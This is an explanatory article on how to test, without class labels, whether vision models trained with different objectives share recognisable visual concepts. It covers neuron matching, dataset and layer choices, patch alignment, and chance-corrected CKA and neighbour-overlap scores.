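# Do vision models trained with different objectives share recognisable visual concepts? How to test it without class labels

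## What the question asks and what it takes to answer it

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, which other software can use to name objects, trace their outlines or find similar images. Engineers choose a training objective, which is a quantity to optimise, such as classification accuracy. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's millions of weights to improve that quantity, so nobody has to write the rules for computing the numbers. Laboratories have chosen very different objectives, and some models learn from the names of objects, some from captions, and some from images without text.

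Researchers who look inside vision models often find parts that respond to concepts people recognise, such as a dog's face, a curve or the colour red. The question is whether models trained with different objectives learn the same concepts. If they do, the concepts probably depend more on the visual world than on the training objective, and a finding about one model has a fair chance of holding for another. Otherwise, researchers need to study each model separately.

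### Five ways to train a vision model

The most familiar objective is classification, in which people assign each training image to one class from a fixed list and the model learns to predict that class. ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), is a standard example. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced another, the vision transformer (ViT). It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which every patch can use information from every other patch. The paper's largest training set had 303 million images in 18,000 classes.

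Captions can replace the fixed list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, the model is trained to predict which of the N² possible pairings are real. Training pulls the vectors of each image and its own caption together and pushes apart the vectors in the N² − N wrong pairs. SigLIP is a later model of the same family.

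A third objective is agreement between views of one image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, a method of this kind, as self-distillation with no labels. A "student" network receives one crop of a photograph and learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that receives another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The loss is −Σ pₜ log pₛ, where pₜ and pₛ are the teacher's and student's outputs written as probabilities. Although the loss uses no labels, the resulting features contain explicit information about object boundaries.

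Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn by predicting the hidden parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of an image's patches and trained the network to predict their pixels, scoring it only on the hidden patches. After training, they discarded the decoder, which predicts the pixels, and kept the encoder, which produces the image's representation.

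Generative models learn to produce images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) added random noise ε to an image and trained the network to predict that noise as ε̂, minimising the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖². To remove noise, a network has to separate it from structure, and *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) found that this objective alone yields features with semantic content, though not necessarily object identities. Researchers now also use diffusion models as feature extractors, but the internals of the transformer versions are much less understood, according to *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

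The families overlap. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), the successor to DINO, combines agreement between crops with a loss on hidden patches. Its training objective uses no labels, but the team built the training set of 142 million images by selecting web pictures similar to those in curated collections such as ImageNet, so human choices of category still shaped the data.

A vision model's training objective does seem to affect how it represents images. *RADIO1D* (2026) compared two widely used recent models, DINOv3 and SigLIP2. DINOv3's patch vectors vary smoothly across the image and follow structures such as fur or a leaf. In SigLIP2, three patch positions stand out from the rest and summarise the whole image. The two models therefore arrange information differently, but this does not show whether their concepts differ.

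### Neurons, features and superposition

An activation is the number that one unit in the network outputs for a given image or patch. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 196 patches. A ViT of the "Base" size has 12 layers, and each layer outputs 768 activations for every patch. The vector of activations for an image or patch at one layer is its representation at that layer. Each of the 768 positions in the vector is a neuron. In a convolutional network, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image.

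A feature is any measurable pattern extracted from a representation. It can be a single neuron or a direction, which is a weighted sum of several neurons. A feature's concept is the visual property it responds to, whether or not that property has a name.

The distinction matters because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic. In the same network they found a clean car detector whose signal was spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition and think it saves neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore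 store more features than it has neurons, with little interference as long as the features that share neurons (cars and dogs, here) rarely appear together.

### Where the question came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, began with the easiest case. They trained four copies of a network modelled on AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, on the same photographs with the same labels. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They then recorded every neuron's activations over a set of test images and correlated each neuron in one network with each neuron in the same layer of another.

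In the first layer, the best-matched neurons correlated at close to 1, while the worst correlated at about 0.3 and had no close counterpart. Groups of neurons often represented the same features but divided them differently among their neurons. For example, if one network uses six neurons to represent human faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching leaves one neuron without a partner.

Five years later, Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the general claim that analogous features form across models and tasks. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, all image classifiers, and they called this evidence anecdotal. They also raised an objection to correlation studies that still applies. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will correlate strongly over ordinary photographs, even though they are different features.

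Neither study compared objectives as different as captioning and denoising. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did match single neurons across supervised, caption-trained, self-supervised and generative models, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that representations become more alike as models grow, even between images and text. Still, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* that it "remains unknown" which visual properties the models converge on.

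### Four claims that need different evidence

Part of the difficulty is that "these models share concepts" can mean at least four things.

1. The representations are similar overall: images that lie close together in one model lie close together in the other.
2. Particular features match: a feature in one model rises and falls over the same images as a feature in the other.
3. People recognise the matched features: after seeing some images that activate one, they can tell which new images will.
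4. The models use the features: changing one changes what the model outputs.

Two models can be similar overall even if their individual neurons don't match. Suppose model A has two neurons, one for fur and one for wheels. Model B encodes the same information rotated by 45 degrees, so its first neuron outputs (fur + wheels)/√2 and its second outputs (wheels − fur)/√2.

| Image | A: fur | A: wheels | B: neuron 1 | B: neuron 2 |
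|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dog in a car | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Empty sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance from the dog to the car is 1.41 in both models, the distance from the dog to the dog in a car is 1 in both, and every other distance matches too, so any score based on distances will show no difference between the two models. But no neuron in B represents fur. Each neuron in A correlates with each neuron in B at 0.71, up to sign, which is still fairly high, but the correlation falls as each neuron in B mixes more neurons from A. If A has d uncorrelated neurons of equal variance and every neuron in B mixes them in equal shares, the correlation is 1/√d. With 256 neurons that is about 0.06, so no neuron in one model resembles any neuron in the other, even though the distances between images are still identical.

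The fur feature is still present in B as a direction, neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and a method that searches for directions could find it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same 45-degree rotation to argue that a code like B's has polysemantic neurons but is not in superposition, because the two features still lie at right angles and rotating back recovers them exactly. However, a test of shared concepts cannot use distances to choose which directions to examine, because, as Mahner and colleagues note, the table of similarities between images stays the same however one rotates a model's axes.

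*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reports something close to this in a real network. The experiment randomly rotated a layer of 256 neurons from an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer can undo it and give exactly the same answers. But the number of distinct human-labelled concepts that individual neurons detected fell by 80%. So, at least in that layer, the axes the network learned match human concepts better than randomly rotated axes do, and a measure of overall similarity misses this difference.

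A low overall similarity score is also weak evidence against shared features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports that standard scores drop when two networks pack the same features into too few neurons and mix them differently. This mixing also lowers scores that map neurons to neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) found, first in toy models, that these scores typically rise once a sparse autoencoder has separated the mixed features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds the activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

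Finding a shared feature does not establish that people can recognise it or that the network uses it, so each needs its own experiment. Two models may share a feature that tracks a statistical regularity no person can see. A feature that everyone recognises may also have no effect on the network's output. Correlations cannot settle whether it does, so one has to alter the activation and measure any change in the output.

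### What "without class labels" rules out

The restriction on class labels applies only to the test, so a ViT trained on 18,000 classes can be included. The test must work without a list of named things to look for. Network Dissection, the best-known method that needs such a list, shows the benefits and drawbacks of using one.

Bau and colleagues merged several annotated image collections into Broden, a dataset in which people had outlined or tagged 584 kinds of object, 234 kinds of part, 47 textures and many other concepts. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and took the positions above that level as the neuron's region M. They compared M with the labelled region L of each concept by intersection over union, |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, summed over the dataset. If a neuron's highest score passed 0.04, they classified it as a detector for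 the concept with that score.

This scores every network on the same scale, in words people understand, and it allowed an early comparison of training objectives. AlexNets trained without labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

Mustapha, Khreich and Masri (2022), in *Inter-model Interpretability*, extended the comparison to 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s. They used Dissect, a later version of the method in which a segmentation network outlines the concepts, of which it has 1,825. They found 144 concepts across the models' final layers and sorted the models into three groups by how many neurons each had for each concept. One group contained the supervised model and most of the models that learn by grouping images. Most of the models in the other two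 groups learn by pushing different images apart.

Their controls are less reassuring, because a network with random weights also received labels. These were for frequent things such as sky, floor and person, but the network's neurons showed no meaning on inspection. Two SimCLR models received fewer labels than the random network, yet they perform well on ordinary tasks, so it seems unlikely that they contain fewer concepts. Mustapha and colleagues suggest that these models encode information differently, and the rotation experiment shows one way that could happen.

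Then there is whatever the list leaves out. Some neurons responded to pianos and got no label, because the method had no way to assign that one. A piano is at least easy to add. Harder cases are properties for which nobody thought to collect labels:

- Textures and contrasts without a name. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a useful sign of an object's edge against a blurred background. They had not anticipated such a feature, and it is unlikely that anyone compiling a vocabulary would have.
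- Cues to perspective and depth. How well the 13 models could estimate the tilt of surfaces had little to do with their concept counts, and Mustapha and colleagues suspect that the task relies on features, perhaps edges or depth, that Dissect does not capture.
- Combinations of parts. InceptionV1 has neurons for a dog's head joined to its neck on the correct side. Broden merges labels that differ only in position, such as left and right, so at best such a neuron would come out as "head" or "dog".

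The gaps in the label vocabulary are widest in the early layers. Bau and colleagues asked people whether the automatic labels described what interpretable neurons respond to. People agreed for 71% of these neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% in its first. For descriptions written by people, agreement in the first layer was 82%, so the neurons were intelligible but the vocabulary lacked words for them.

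Neurons can also share a label without responding to the same feature. Dissect may label neurons that respond to wheels, wing mirrors or smooth edges as "car" if their activations overlap enough with cars. Two models could therefore each have forty "car" neurons but no features in common.

Mustapha and colleagues propose comparing activations between models directly, which only requires giving both models the same images. Each feature's activations form a list of numbers, one per image or patch, and two lists can be compared without naming the features. People can name them afterwards by looking at the images.

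## Choosing the models, images and layers

Comparing activations directly requires no vocabulary, but researchers still have to choose the models, the images and the layer to record from. Each choice affects what a match, or a failure to find one, can mean.

### Varied collections and controlled sets

The easiest way to get models trained with different objectives is to download published ones. Mahner and colleagues collected 162 models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which exchange information between patches through plain fully connected layers) and 3 hybrids. A feature that recurs across such a collection probably doesn't depend on any one way of building a model, but it may still depend on shared data, since many public models were trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

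Differences between models are harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data or Language Supervision* that the published CLIP processed 12.8 billion images during training, counting repeats, while DINO processed 384 million. If CLIP has a feature that DINO lacks, the cause could be the captions, 33 times as much training, or a different mix of pictures.

To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues trained a CLIP model and a DINO model from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same ViT-B/16 architecture and training schedule. The two models scored about the same on ImageNet classification, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. When each was connected to a language model, the CLIP version correctly answered 47.5% of questions about text in images, and the DINO version 40.0%. Since both models were trained on the same images, CLIP's captions seem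 to explain that gap.

The gap closed at a larger scale. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP, MAE and DINOv2-style models on the same 2 billion web images. The DINOv2-style model caught up with CLIP on text and charts at 7 billion parameters and 8 billion images processed. Changing only the data also had a large effect. A smaller DINOv2-style model's score on chart questions rose from 23.3 to 47.5 when it was trained on just the 1.3% of images that mainly showed charts and documents. So a difference found in a controlled comparison may hold only for the data and scale used.

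Few laboratories can train such models for every test, but three existing sets come close to varying only the objective.

The Taskonomy networks have the tightest controls. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), in *Taskonomy*, trained a network for each of 26 tasks, including removing noise, finding edges, estimating depth and classifying objects. All the networks have the same ResNet-50 encoder, training settings and training images. Only the loss and the decoder, which turns the encoder's output into an answer, vary with the task. Random starting weights also produce differences between representations, as Li and colleagues saw in their four copies of one network, so *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) slightly overstates the effect of these controls when it argues that the differences can arise only from the task.

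The set has other limits:

- All 4 million images show the insides of about 600 buildings, so the networks had little chance to learn a feature for, say, dog faces or wheels. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used these networks precisely to isolate the objective, but found that networks trained on ImageNet predicted the activity of a monkey's visual area V4 better.
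- For tasks such as scene classification, the labels came from other trained networks, so those encoders partly imitate earlier classifiers.
- A last layer compresses the encoder's 2,048 channels to 8. Eight neurons can hardly represent one concept each, so a test of individual features should record before that layer.

The SLIP family can be used to compare training on captioned images with training on images alone. *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) used 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr uploads, and three objectives. The first is CLIP's. The second is SimCLR's, which pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of an image and pushes apart those of different images. The third, SLIP's, adds the two losses together. Training three sizes of ViT with each objective gives nine models, all trained for 25 epochs (passes through the data).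 However, CLIP received crops covering at least half of each picture, while SimCLR received more heavily altered copies, with changed colours among other things. A difference in colour features could therefore come from the alterations rather than from the captions. The penalty on large weights also differs, at 0.5 for CLIP and 0.1 for SLIP.

A third set consists of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs without the class names. Mahner and colleagues use ten. Some, such as SimCLR, MoCo and SwAV, learn by comparing or grouping images. Others solve puzzles, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated (RotNet) or how its tiles have been shuffled (Jigsaw). Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, used nine ResNet-50s and included an ordinary classifier, which is a useful addition because it learned from the same kind of pictures with labels. However,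 different groups developed these methods, and their training recipes vary. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* lists how its own contrastive models differ from SimCLR in the altered views of images, the way other images are stored for comparison, and the network.

With nine or ten models, only large effects of the objective will stand out from the variation between individual models. A reasonable plan is to look for shared features in a varied collection and use the controlled sets to test whether the objective explains the features that aren't shared.

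### Why one set of images is not enough

Two models may represent photographs of animals similarly but satellite images quite differently. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) measured how much the similarity between models varies across 23 datasets. It compared 64 models: 30 supervised classifiers, 20 self-supervised models, which learn from images alone, and 14 image-text models such as CLIP. Ten of the datasets contain varied natural images, six cover a single domain such as flowers or aircraft, four are specialised (medical and satellite images), and three are "structured", a group that includes textures and faces.

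For each dataset, they scored every pair of models with linear CKA, a number from 0 to 1 that is high when two models arrange the images in similar ways. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so each dataset A has a list s(A) of 2,016 scores. The consistency of two datasets A and B is the Pearson correlation between s(A) and s(B). It is high if the pairs that are relatively alike on A are also relatively alike on B, even if all the scores on B are lower.

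Across all pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of model pairs therefore stays mostly the same from one dataset to another, but their scores are less consistent, especially for pairs of middling similarity. A correlation of 0.756 leaves about 43% of the variance in one dataset's scores unexplained by the other's.

The training objective had more effect than architecture or size on how consistent the relations between models were across datasets. Relations among self-supervised models were the most stable, and those between image-text models and classifiers were the least. The image-text models were the most alike, while the self-supervised models differed more from one another, but in much the same way on every dataset. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a model categories that suit some datasets and not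 others. Another explanation they offer is that the layer they recorded in self-supervised models may lie further from the training task.

The word "drives" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports, because training objective and training data vary together in this collection. All nine models trained on ImageNet-21k, the version with about 21,000 classes, are classifiers. All seven trained on billions of images are image-text models, and no image-text model was trained on ImageNet. As a check, the team compared six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a large ViT for each type of objective, with the wider groups. The pattern held, which makes architecture and size unlikely explanations, but the reference models still differ in training data. In a separate experiment with four convolutional architectures, versions trained on photographs of places gave more consistent similarities than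 versions trained on ImageNet, so training data has some influence too.

The choice of test images also affects how well the results support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which links better performance to more similar representations. On the single-domain datasets, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations.

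A test of shared concepts would therefore benefit from several dissimilar image sets, with results reported separately for each. Datasets of varied natural images gave similar results, so adding another of that kind reveals little. Results on aircraft and medical images matched those on almost no other dataset. The study measured whole representations, but individual features probably depend on the images at least as much. A fur detector has nothing to respond to in satellite photographs, so the absence of a match there is not evidence about whether models share a concept of fur.

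The number of images needed depends on the similarity measure and on how rare the features are. Linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that emphasises each image's nearest neighbours needed 30,000. Rare features need more images because a concept that appears in one image per thousand will appear only about ten times in 10,000, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

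### Which layer to record

Most comparisons use the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Mahner and colleagues chose it because it is closest to the model's behaviour. This layer is easy to identify in a classifier, but other models have extra parts at the end. In SLIP, one projection turns the encoder's output into 512 numbers for matching with captions, and another turns it into 256 numbers for comparing altered copies of an image. Recording before these projections gives a comparable layer in all nine models.

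The last layer isn't always the most informative. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained to match images with text whose best general-purpose representations are in its intermediate layers. Comparing only outputs could miss features that such a model shares with others. Layers at the same depth in two models also aren't necessarily at the same stage of processing, so layer 6 of one ViT may correspond best to layer 9 of another. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with the same architecture organise their intermediate layers very differently when their training objectives and data differ.

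Recording at several depths is therefore safer. Chen and Bonner examined layers throughout each network except the final one, and Mahner and colleagues repeated their main analysis at three earlier depths. But a wider search also finds more accidental matches. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers, and the best of 144 scores will look good even when no real match exists, so any null baseline has to include the same search.

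### Whole images or patches

There is also a choice of which vectors to use within a layer. Most ViTs have a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the whole image, alongside the patch vectors. Ciernik and colleagues used this token for their ViTs. In a convolutional network, averaging over all positions serves the same purpose.

Whole-image vectors suit concepts such as "kitchen" but can hide small ones. If a feature has an activation of 1 on four of 196 patches and 0 on the rest, its average is about 0.02, which is easily lost in noise. Taking the maximum instead keeps the 1, but a single stray patch can determine the result.

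Using patches also helps with Olah and colleagues' objection that detectors for fur and for dog bodies correlate over whole photographs. In individual patches, their activations should differ wherever a dog's body has no visible fur texture or fur appears on something else.

A patch vector may not describe its own patch. In SigLIP2, three positions summarise the whole image, and positions like these could dominate a correlation. Plotting each position's average activation over many images should reveal them, so that researchers can exclude them from the comparison.

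### Lining up the patches

Two models' patches are comparable only if they cover the same part of the picture, so both models need the same crop. Ciernik and colleagues resized every image to 256 pixels, cropped the central 224 × 224 pixels and then applied each model's own colour scaling.

Even then the grids may differ. At 224 pixels, a model with 16-pixel patches has a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. A model with 14-pixel patches, such as DINOv2, has a grid of 16 by 16, or 256. The usual remedy is bilinear interpolation, which estimates the value at a point as a weighted average of the four nearest patches. To move the finer map onto the coarser grid, one finds the centre of each 16-pixel patch and weights the 14-pixel patches around it by how close they are. Along one edge of the image, the first four positions work out as follows:

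| 16-pixel patch | Its centre (pixels) | Nearest 14-pixel centres | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 7 and 21 | 0.93 and 0.07 |
| 2nd | 24 | 21 and 35 | 0.79 and 0.21 |
| 3rd | 40 | 35 and 49 | 0.64 and 0.36 |
| 4th | 56 | 49 and 63 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

In two dimensions, interpolation multiplies the horizontal and vertical weights. If only the nearest patch is active, with an activation of 1, the interpolated value is 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.86, in the top-left corner and 0.25 in the fourth row and fourth column. Interpolation blurs some parts of the image more than others and weakens small features more than large ones, so resizing may partly explain a low correlation for a small feature.

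Interpolating to the finer grid avoids discarding detail but adds no information, so 256 values computed from 196 patches still amount to 196 measurements. Fan and colleagues resized every model's output to 576 positions (a 24 by 24 grid), which is convenient for input to a language model but would exaggerate the sample size in a correlation test.

Some grids can be matched without interpolation. A 256-pixel image gives the model with 16-pixel patches a 16-by-16 grid, though it may not have trained at that resolution. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has a 7-by-7 grid at 224 pixels, so averaging the 14-by-14 grid in two-by-two blocks makes the two grids match exactly.

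It is better to compute sparse autoencoder features on the model's own grid and then resize the resulting map. These features usually output zero below a threshold, and averaging neighbouring patches first can push a small pattern under it. For a direction, either step can come first, because projecting onto a direction and interpolating are both weighted sums.

### How class labels return unnoticed

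Class labels can influence a test through its images, models or tools, even if its calculations don't use them. Agreement about categories may then be mistaken for agreement about visual concepts in general.

Class labels can influence a model trained without them through the choice of training images. Going by Fan and colleagues' list of what DINOv2's curated training set contains, about 112 million of its 142 million images come from ImageNet or resemble pictures in it. If DINOv2 and a classifier share a feature, ImageNet's choice of categories may be the reason. Repeating the comparison with one of Fan and colleagues' models, which use DINOv2's method on less curated web images, would test that.

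Class-balanced sampling is common, but it makes the list of classes determine how often each concept appears. Ciernik and colleagues, for instance, sampled their larger datasets this way, taking ten images from each ImageNet class. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so over a tenth of a balanced sample shows dogs. Dog features therefore have many more chances to match than features for crowds or handwriting. Deleting the labels doesn't help, because, as Mu and colleagues write, ImageNet "even without labels is a highly curated and class-balanced dataset". When they trained SimCLR on YFCC photographs instead of ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.5% to 64.0%. Researchers can check for this effect by repeating the matching on images drawn at random from an uncurated collection such as YFCC100M and seeing which shared features disappear.

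Class-conditioned generators can produce misleading matches. Researchers often compare a generative model with a classifier by showing the classifier images that the generator created. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, generated 50,000 images for this purpose, balanced across the ImageNet classes. Such a generator receives the class as an input, so one of its neurons could track that input without detecting anything visual and still correlate with a classifier's neuron for the same class. One check is to generate many images from a single class. The label is then constant and cannot produce a correlation, so any match that persists must reflect something that varies between the images. Another check is to give the generator real photographs with added noise and no class, if it can run without one.

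In object-centred datasets, each picture shows one thing, usually in the middle. Mahner and colleagues used THINGS, with 12 images for each of 1,854 kinds of object. These datasets favour features for whole objects over features for layout, background or the relations between things. They can also create false matches between patches, because any two features that respond to the centre of an image will correlate. One can detect this by pairing each image in one model with a different image in the other while keeping patch positions the same, so that any remaining correlation comes from position alone. Mahner and colleagues also repeated their analysis on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from odd angles, and the ranking of models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.81). This suggests that clutter has little effect on the ranking, but ObjectNet still consists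 of everyday objects, so street scenes, textures or uncurated photographs would be a harder test.

Some methods build a separate dictionary of features for each class. For example, they collect pictures of zebras and break the model's activations on them into recurring patterns, so the dictionary can contain only patterns found in those pictures. A stripe feature that responds to zebras, shirts and zebra crossings may then appear as three separate entries, or as one entry that looks specific to zebras. Comparing two models class by class also means that every match falls within a class. Testing each entry on images of all kinds shows whether it responds outside its class, and fitting a single dictionary to the pooled images avoids the problem.

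Labels can return after the matching if a caption-trained model such as CLIP is used to name the features. The usual procedure compares a feature's most activating images with a fixed list of words and picks the closest word. CLIP is also more sensitive to some kinds of similarity than others. Liu and colleagues searched for image pairs that either CLIP or DINO scored as very similar (above 0.8) and the other model scored below 0.5. The pairs that CLIP scored as similar tended to share a type of object or written words, while DINO's tended to share colours or style. CLIP may therefore name a feature for red things "fire engine", which makes the feature look more like a category than it is. If CLIP is also one of the models under test, its own features may get better names than those of the other models.

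Names should therefore not be used to decide which features match. Giving the naming model random sets of images shows how often it produces a name when the images have nothing in common. Grey or rearranged versions of the images test more directly whether a feature responds to colour or texture. If a feature named "fire engine" stops responding when the picture loses its colour but still responds to a red wall, the name is wrong.

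## Measuring overall similarity against chance

The simplest way to compare two models is to run them on the same images and measure the overall similarity of their representations. Researchers usually summarise this in a single number, most often linear CKA or mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. Both are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated models would score.

### Two scores and what they ignore

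Let X be a table with a row for each of n images and a column for each neuron in the first model, and let Y be the same table for the second model. After subtracting the mean of each column, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

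Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged. The two models in the earlier fur-and-wheels example would therefore score 1. Stretching some directions more than others changes the score. Suppose two models each have one neuron for fur and one for wheels, uncorrelated and with equal variance. Multiplying the fur neuron by 3 in one model lowers CKA from 1 to 0.78, although both models contain the same two features.

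Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identity of each image's neighbours. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the k images nearest to image i in the two models, then

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that on average three of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Any change to the distances that preserves these neighbour sets leaves the score unchanged.

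A difference in training objective can produce such a change, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Plato to Aristotle* for a simplified mathematical model of two contrastive objectives, the type that CLIP and SimCLR use. Given enough data, the two learners agree on the order of all distances, but one compresses the large ones. At one setting, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Neighbour overlap is then perfect, while CKA stays below 1. The differences between real models are less regular. When Shi and colleagues compared pretrained vision models with language models, allowing for any order-preserving distortion explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement over distances than a straight-line fit did.

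### Why unrelated models score above zero

Two models whose neurons are all independent random noise of equal variance share nothing, so their CKA should be 0. But in any finite set of images, each neuron in one model will correlate slightly with each neuron in the other by chance. CKA squares these correlations before adding them, so positive and negative ones don't cancel.

If both models have d neurons, the numerator is about nd² and the denominator about n²d + nd², so the chance level is about d/(n + d). The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), because the second model's neighbours are effectively a random draw from the other n − 1 images.

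| Images | Chance CKA, d = 768 | Chance overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |

Two ViT-Base models could in principle have a CKA of 0.43 on about a thousand images and still have nothing in common. Wider models also score higher by chance, so it is easy to mistake an effect of size for growing similarity.

Real activations are spread more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues give its exact value as √(P_A P_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of images and P is a model's participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions over which its activations are spread. Two models with a participation ratio of 50 would score about 0.05 by chance on 1,024 images, however many neurons they had. The participation ratio differs between layers, so researchers have to measure the chance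 level for each comparison.

Greater width also inflates the score of related models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for a fixed number of images, the measured CKA of two partly similar models approaches 1 as the models become wider, whatever their true CKA. In the isotropic case, two models of width 768 with a true CKA of 0.25 would score about 0.57 on 1,024 images.

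A debiased version of CKA removes most of this inflation by leaving out each image's inner product with itself. When images are paired at random, it averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 for 1,024 images.

Neighbour overlap has a different problem with sample size. If k stays at 10 while the collection grows, the ten nearest images become more alike, so overlap depends on finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased a set of COCO photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, and overlap between pairs of vision models typically fell by a little more than half. Scores stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of images, provided k was at least 10. Interpreting an overlap score therefore requires knowing both k and the number of images.

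### Shuffling the images to find the chance level

A second kind of inflation comes from scoring every pair of layers and reporting only the highest score. There is good reason to search all the layers, because *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between all layers of several models and found that the final layers never gave the highest score.

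The best accidental score rises with the number of layer pairs compared. If the accidental scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 (from two 12-layer models) would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 576 (from two 24-layer models) about 3.1. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still tend to get higher best scores by chance.

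Gröger and colleagues correct for width and layer search together by destroying the pairing between images and repeating the whole analysis:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score. This is the observed score.
2. Shuffle the images in the second model, using the same new order at every layer. Each image in the first model now has a random partner, while the structure within each model stays intact.
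3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, with K at least 200.
4. Sort the observed score and the K shuffled scores together from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false positives. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
5. Compute the calibrated score as (observed − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace any negative result with 0.

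For example, if the observed score is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19. With the same threshold, an observed score of 0.18 becomes 0, and a perfect score of 1 remains 1.

The order of the steps matters. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores for synthetic models with nothing in common.

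The method assumes that any image can be swapped with any other. Frames from the same video break this assumption, so the shuffle should either move each video's frames together or reorder them only within that video. A positive calibrated score shows only that the models are not completely unrelated. Two models could get a positive score because both track an image's overall brightness. Networks with random weights, which Herbst and colleagues include among their baselines, help to show how much similarity arises without training.

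### The Platonic hypothesis and its revision

These corrections matter most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their objectives, data or type of input. In the best-known test, a vision model processed 1,024 Wikipedia images and a language model processed their captions. The more capable the language model, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with the vision model's.

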